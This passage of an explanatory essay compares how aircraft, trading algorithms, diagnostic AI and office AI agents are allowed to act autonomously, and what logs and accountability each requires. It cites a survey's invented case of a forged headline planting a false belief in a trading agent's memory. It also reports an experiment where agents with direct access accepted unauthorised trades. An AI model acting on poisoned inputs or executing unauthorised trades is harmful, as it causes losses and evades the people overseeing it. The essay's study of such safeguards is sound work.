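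Recordings can also be lost through routine overwriting. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder held only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Later that year, Congress required airliners to have 25-hour voice recorders and gave airlines until 2030 to replace the old ones.

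An airliner may fly for a short time with a broken recorder. American rules generally allow three days of flying if the other recorder works. European rules allow up to eight more flights within 72 hours. If the lane-keeping car's recorder fails, the car has to hand control back to the driver at once.

The difference makes sense because the airliner still has two pilots and another recorder, and it is very unlikely to crash. Airlines have recently had about one fatal accident in every five million flights, so an aircraft that makes 12 flights in three days has roughly a 1 in 400,000 chance of having one. An office agent that makes one serious mistake in a thousand actions could easily make several during an afternoon without a log. How long a system may run unrecorded should therefore depend on how often it goes wrong as well as how much harm it can do.

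When passengers die on an international flight, the airline has to pay their families up to roughly $200,000 for each passenger, even if it did nothing wrong. Above that, it can escape liability by proving that it was not negligent. It can try to recover what it pays from the manufacturer.

Even this system has failed badly. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after automatic software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Divers recovered the data recorder within days, its data revealed the fault, and Boeing warned airlines about it in early November. Regulators judged the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on a repair, so they let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

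### Markets after the flash crash

Trading algorithms buy and sell without anyone approving each order, because a price may last only milliseconds. People set limits beforehand, and brokers and exchanges record every order. Much of the American version of this arrangement is a response to two failures.

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the US stock market and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and began trading them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and the Dow Jones index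 fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9% on the day, before recovering most of the loss within minutes.

The algorithm had followed its instructions, so having a person approve each sale, even if possible, would probably have added little. A limit on price would have helped. American exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly, and an SEC rule from November 2010 requires brokers to apply automatic limits before orders reach the market.

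Those limits didn't work at Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012. Before the market opened, a technician failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers. An old function on that server started running again and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In its 2013 order against the company, the SEC found that 212 customer orders had produced more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to software that could stop the orders.

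Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, engineers made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight's failure weakens the case for letting whoever bears the losses choose the safeguards. The company bore nearly all of the loss, so it had a strong financial reason to be careful, yet it put faulty software into use without an effective way to stop it. The loss led to its takeover by a rival in 2013. Other brokers may have become more careful as a result, but that did not help Knight's shareholders.

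### The price of a complete audit trail

The flash crash also showed how hard it was to reconstruct trading across many exchanges. The two regulators needed almost five months to publish their report. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order in US shares and options from the customer's broker through every change, cancellation and trade. Brokers must keep their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds so that investigators can put events in order.

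The database costs far more than regulators expected. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the central system would cost at most about $55 million a year to run. The budget for 2024 was about $250 million. Critics also objected to one database holding the personal details of millions of investors.

In February 2025, the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for dividing the system's cost between exchanges and brokers, and in September the SEC granted further exemptions to make the system cheaper. Leaving out the names seems a reasonable way to save money. An investigator can still see a suspicious pattern of orders and ask the broker for the customer's name, although a case that involves many brokers will take longer.

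European law also requires firms to test their trading algorithms, monitor them in real time and keep records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from suppliers. The firm is therefore clearly the one that answers to the regulator, even if it later argues with its supplier about the cost.

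### Why an order trail is not enough for an AI trader

Ren and colleagues explain in a November 2026 survey why these records fit AI agents less well. Existing rules assume that somebody wrote down a trading system's logic, that its internal state is an account book the firm checks every day, and that the same inputs will make it act the same way again. An AI agent may break all three assumptions because it gives reasons in free text that may be wrong, keeps its own memory, and may act differently when an auditor repeats the test.

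They illustrate the problem with an invented trade. On day one, an agent reads a forged headline about an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. It buys 2,000 shares on day three and 1,000 on day five. On day nine, the firm investigates a loss. An order trail would accurately show both purchases but not that they came from one false belief in the agent's memory, so the firm might correct the headline and leave the belief in place.

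To reconstruct a decision like this, Ren and colleagues want a record of five things:

- the inputs, with the time each arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the link between the order and its purpose
- the version and settings of the model
- anything a person did to approve or change the decision

None of the reviewed studies recorded all five, and the most complete one recorded three. Researchers most often kept the agent's reasoning, which is easy to save but weak evidence. They seldom recorded who had allowed a trade.

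Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional, partly because they could read some studies only in summary. Their survey also covers only research, so banks may keep better records privately. Still, a bank that wanted to copy a published design would not find one with a complete record.

One experiment in the survey suggests a safer way to build such agents. The agent can only propose a trade, and ordinary software outside the model checks the agent's identity, its mandate and any approvals before issuing a permission for that trade alone. Of 36 unauthorised trades, an agent with direct access accepted all of them, an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and this design accepted none. It still allowed all eight legitimate trades. The test was small, and its designers present it only as a demonstration of the mechanism. The design also produces a record of authorisation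 that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models. The new version excludes AI agents because the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank that uses an agent must still follow the ordinary trading rules, but it has less guidance from supervisors on how to check the agent itself.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

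In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first medical AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

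Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics and published the results in 2018. It detected 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those who didn't. If 100 of 1,000 patients had that level of disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 80 others to a specialist unnecessarily. A needless appointment does little harm. A missed case matters more, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another test within a year.

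It may be better to compare the test with no examination at all. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so a test at their usual clinic can find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. The clinic can also keep the photographs, which few other agents' records match for convenience, so a specialist can look at the same evidence if someone disputes the result.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. No general rule required this. The promise was probably good business, because a family doctor who can't interpret retinal images is unlikely to want liability for the software's reading of them. It was also affordable, since the company knew the error rate and the system does only one thing.

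### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial that would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, under an agreement that relaxes some of the state's usual rules. The system covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not addictive painkillers or other controlled drugs, and it can't start a new treatment. It asks patients about their symptoms and medical history and refers doubtful cases to a doctor.

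Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may act alone in that class, so its permission widens as its record improves. Even if none of the 250 contained a serious mistake, the rule of thumb used earlier for the $100,000 errors would give 95% confidence only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1.2%. Later checks on renewals that the system issues alone therefore matter at least as much as the first 250 reviews.

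The evidence available at the start was encouraging but indirect. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, and so differed in about four. Those cases didn't test prescription renewals, and agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that a plan was right. A renewal can also go wrong because a patient leaves out something, such as a new pregnancy, that neither a doctor nor software would see in the file.

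Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system, so an injured patient has someone to claim from. Much as with the eye test, the state's reason for the trial is that patients who can't get a renewal in time may stop taking a drug they need, and the delay can do more harm than an occasional wrong renewal. The agreement binds Doctronic but gives other companies no general permission.

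### Advice for office agents

For agents that handle email, files and code, most of the detailed rules are only advice. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Its companion report, also by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles for managing agents, one of which is auditability. It divides the work as follows:

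- **The agent's developer** builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and gives users a way to see what the agent did for them.
- **The deployer** adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts.
- **Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents** keeps the trail connected between agents and between companies.

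In the email case, the developer would have to make sure the software could log the blocked draft. The company would have to protect that log and act on it. If a second agent had looked up the customer, whoever coordinated the two agents would have to link the lookup to the email. Nobody would be responsible for linking such records when agents from different companies deal with each other directly, without a coordinator.

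Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tampering, and its requirements don't apply yet. Bengio and colleagues use it as one of their main examples of regulators converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They seem to overstate how far regulators have converged.

Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but companies must still obey the law on contracts, negligence and personal data.

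Security agencies have given similar advice. China's national computer emergency centre recommends a complete system for auditing the logs of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. The US standards institute NIST warns that defences which stop known attempts to hijack an agent can fail against new ones, so a company has to keep testing. None of this requires an agent to have a licence before it starts work, or a recorder like the one in a car.

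Companies can adopt such a recorder voluntarily. Amazon's security guidance, which Bengio and colleagues describe, recommends designing agents to lose some independence automatically when the software detects a security problem. A company could apply the lane-keeping rule in the same way, with a gateway that blocks every consequential action while the log is down. Some harmless faults would also stop the agent, but a short delay matters little for most office tasks.

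Agents could also identify themselves to outsiders. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from. If the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police had been signed and the website had checked the signature, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic without waiting for the company to find it.

### What makes a setting permissive

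The settings where regulators have knowingly allowed a system to act alone tend to share four features. The task is limited, for example to one kind of road or one eye disease. The records follow a standard, so an investigator knows what to expect. Someone outside the company has the power to investigate. And anyone harmed, or at least the regulator, knows which company is accountable.

These features depend on each other. Digital Diagnostics could promise to pay for mistakes because the task was narrow enough that it could measure them. A standard record is of little use to a victim if no outsider can demand it, as the dispute over Tesla's missing file showed.

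General-purpose agents lack all four by default. The same agent can book a flight, edit a database and write to a customer, so no test covers everything it might do. Engineers have a common format for describing agents' steps and tool calls, but Ren and colleagues find that it leaves out facts an auditor of trades would need, such as the purpose of an order. No public body routinely investigates agents' mistakes, and the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in needed an invitation from OpenAI. When an agent causes harm, who pays for it often depends on a contract that the victim never saw.

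A company can supply some of these features itself. If it limits an agent to issuing refunds under $25, logs every refund in a fixed format and promises to correct mistakes at its own expense, the agent becomes more like the eye test. There would still be no outside investigator, but few customers would want one for such small amounts.

The four features don't fully explain what is allowed. Airliners have all of them and still need two pilots, partly because a rare mistake could kill hundreds of people and partly because nobody has shown that one pilot is enough. Autonomy is even harder to allow in weapons, because many people object to machines deciding to kill, however good their record is. Office agents, by contrast, have great freedom with none of the four features, mainly because no regulator had to approve them first and most of their actions are easy to reverse. So their freedom is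 poor evidence that anyone has weighed the risks.

| Setting | What the system may do alone | Required record | Who answers | Why the balance is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping cars | Drive on separated roads up to 130 km/h | Changes of control, faults and collisions; no recorder, no automated driving | Driver or company, under national law | The driver can take over, but someone must be able to prove who was driving |
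| Driverless cars | Drive within approved conditions | Timed events, plus sensor data and images around a trigger | Depends on the country; in Britain, an authorised company | Nobody in the car can approve or take over |
| Airliners | Fly most of the route under two pilots | 25 hours of flight data, plus cockpit sound | The airline first | Accidents are rare but can kill hundreds |
| Trading algorithms | Trade within preset limits | Every order, change and trade | The trading firm | Approval is too slow, and errors spread in minutes |
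| Eye-disease test | Diagnose one disease | Result in the patient's file | The maker, by its own promise | The task is narrow, and many patients would otherwise go untested |
| Utah renewals | Renew about 190 drugs | Prescription records, with doctors' review of early cases | The insured company | Gaps in treatment also do harm |
| Office agents | Whatever the deployer permits | Usually none specific to agents | Contracts and general law | Most actions are reversible, and few rules exist yet |
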